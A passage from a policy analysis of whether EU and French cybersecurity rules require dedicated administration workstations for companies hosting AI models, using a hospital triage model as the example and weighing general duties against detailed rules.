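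None of these texts directly requires the company to use a dedicated workstation. With 120 employees, it would normally be an important entity, and objective 19 covers only essential entities. A large hospital would normally be essential. ANSSI's draft states that the hospital remains responsible for a system it outsources, and that the workstation requirement extends to anyone it appoints to administer its systems. The hospital would therefore need to require the workstation in its contract with the company. Without that clause, an engineer could still replace the triage model from an ordinary laptop, and the hospital would be accountable.

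The cloud provider has to protect the systems that run its data centres and isolate its customers from one another, but it doesn't decide which of the company's engineers can overwrite the model. Renting out GPUs doesn't make it the provider of the triage system under the AI Act.

A model's maker may have no cybersecurity duty under the AI Act if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Even if the model is above the threshold, its maker can't control what happens to a copy on someone else's servers. So the hosting company has to check the files it downloads and keep them unchanged, whoever made them.

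### Whether the law should require a workstation

Only France's rules mention a dedicated workstation. Under Regulation 2024/2690, Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, the company can choose whether to use one.

General wording lasts longer than a list of equipment. Such a list may suit an office with its own servers but not a company that administers everything through a cloud console. General wording also lets small organisations find cheaper solutions. During the French debate, the deputy Virginie Duby-Muller warned that protecting small companies and local authorities must not mean suffocating them.

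A detailed rule can also draw attention to the wrong place. For example, a company that has just bought new laptops to satisfy an inspector might postpone work on its build servers, even though the March attack on LiteLLM went through a build server.

A company under pressure to save money can choose the cheapest interpretation of "logical" separation or "adequate" protection, and an inspector then needs expertise and time to prove that the choice was unreasonable. By contrast, an inspector can check a requirement for a separate physical computer in an afternoon, and a hospital can copy it into a contract.

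Companies don't always take basic precautions, even when they have the means. In autumn 2026, attackers sabotaged refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and France attributed the attack to Iran. Alliancy reports that the attack's technical level was only average, and that ANSSI called the security gaps a "heresy" because the large retail groups had the skills to close them. This supports binding rules more than detailed ones, since a properly enforced general duty might have been enough.

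France's draft combines the two approaches by making the objective compulsory and the listed methods optional. For model releases, this seems better than the EU regulation's wording, because a company that wants to use another method has a clear standard to compare it with. The draft's weak point is its exception for "operational" reasons. Nearly every AI team could claim that a second computer slows its work, so the protection will depend on how often ANSSI accepts that reason.
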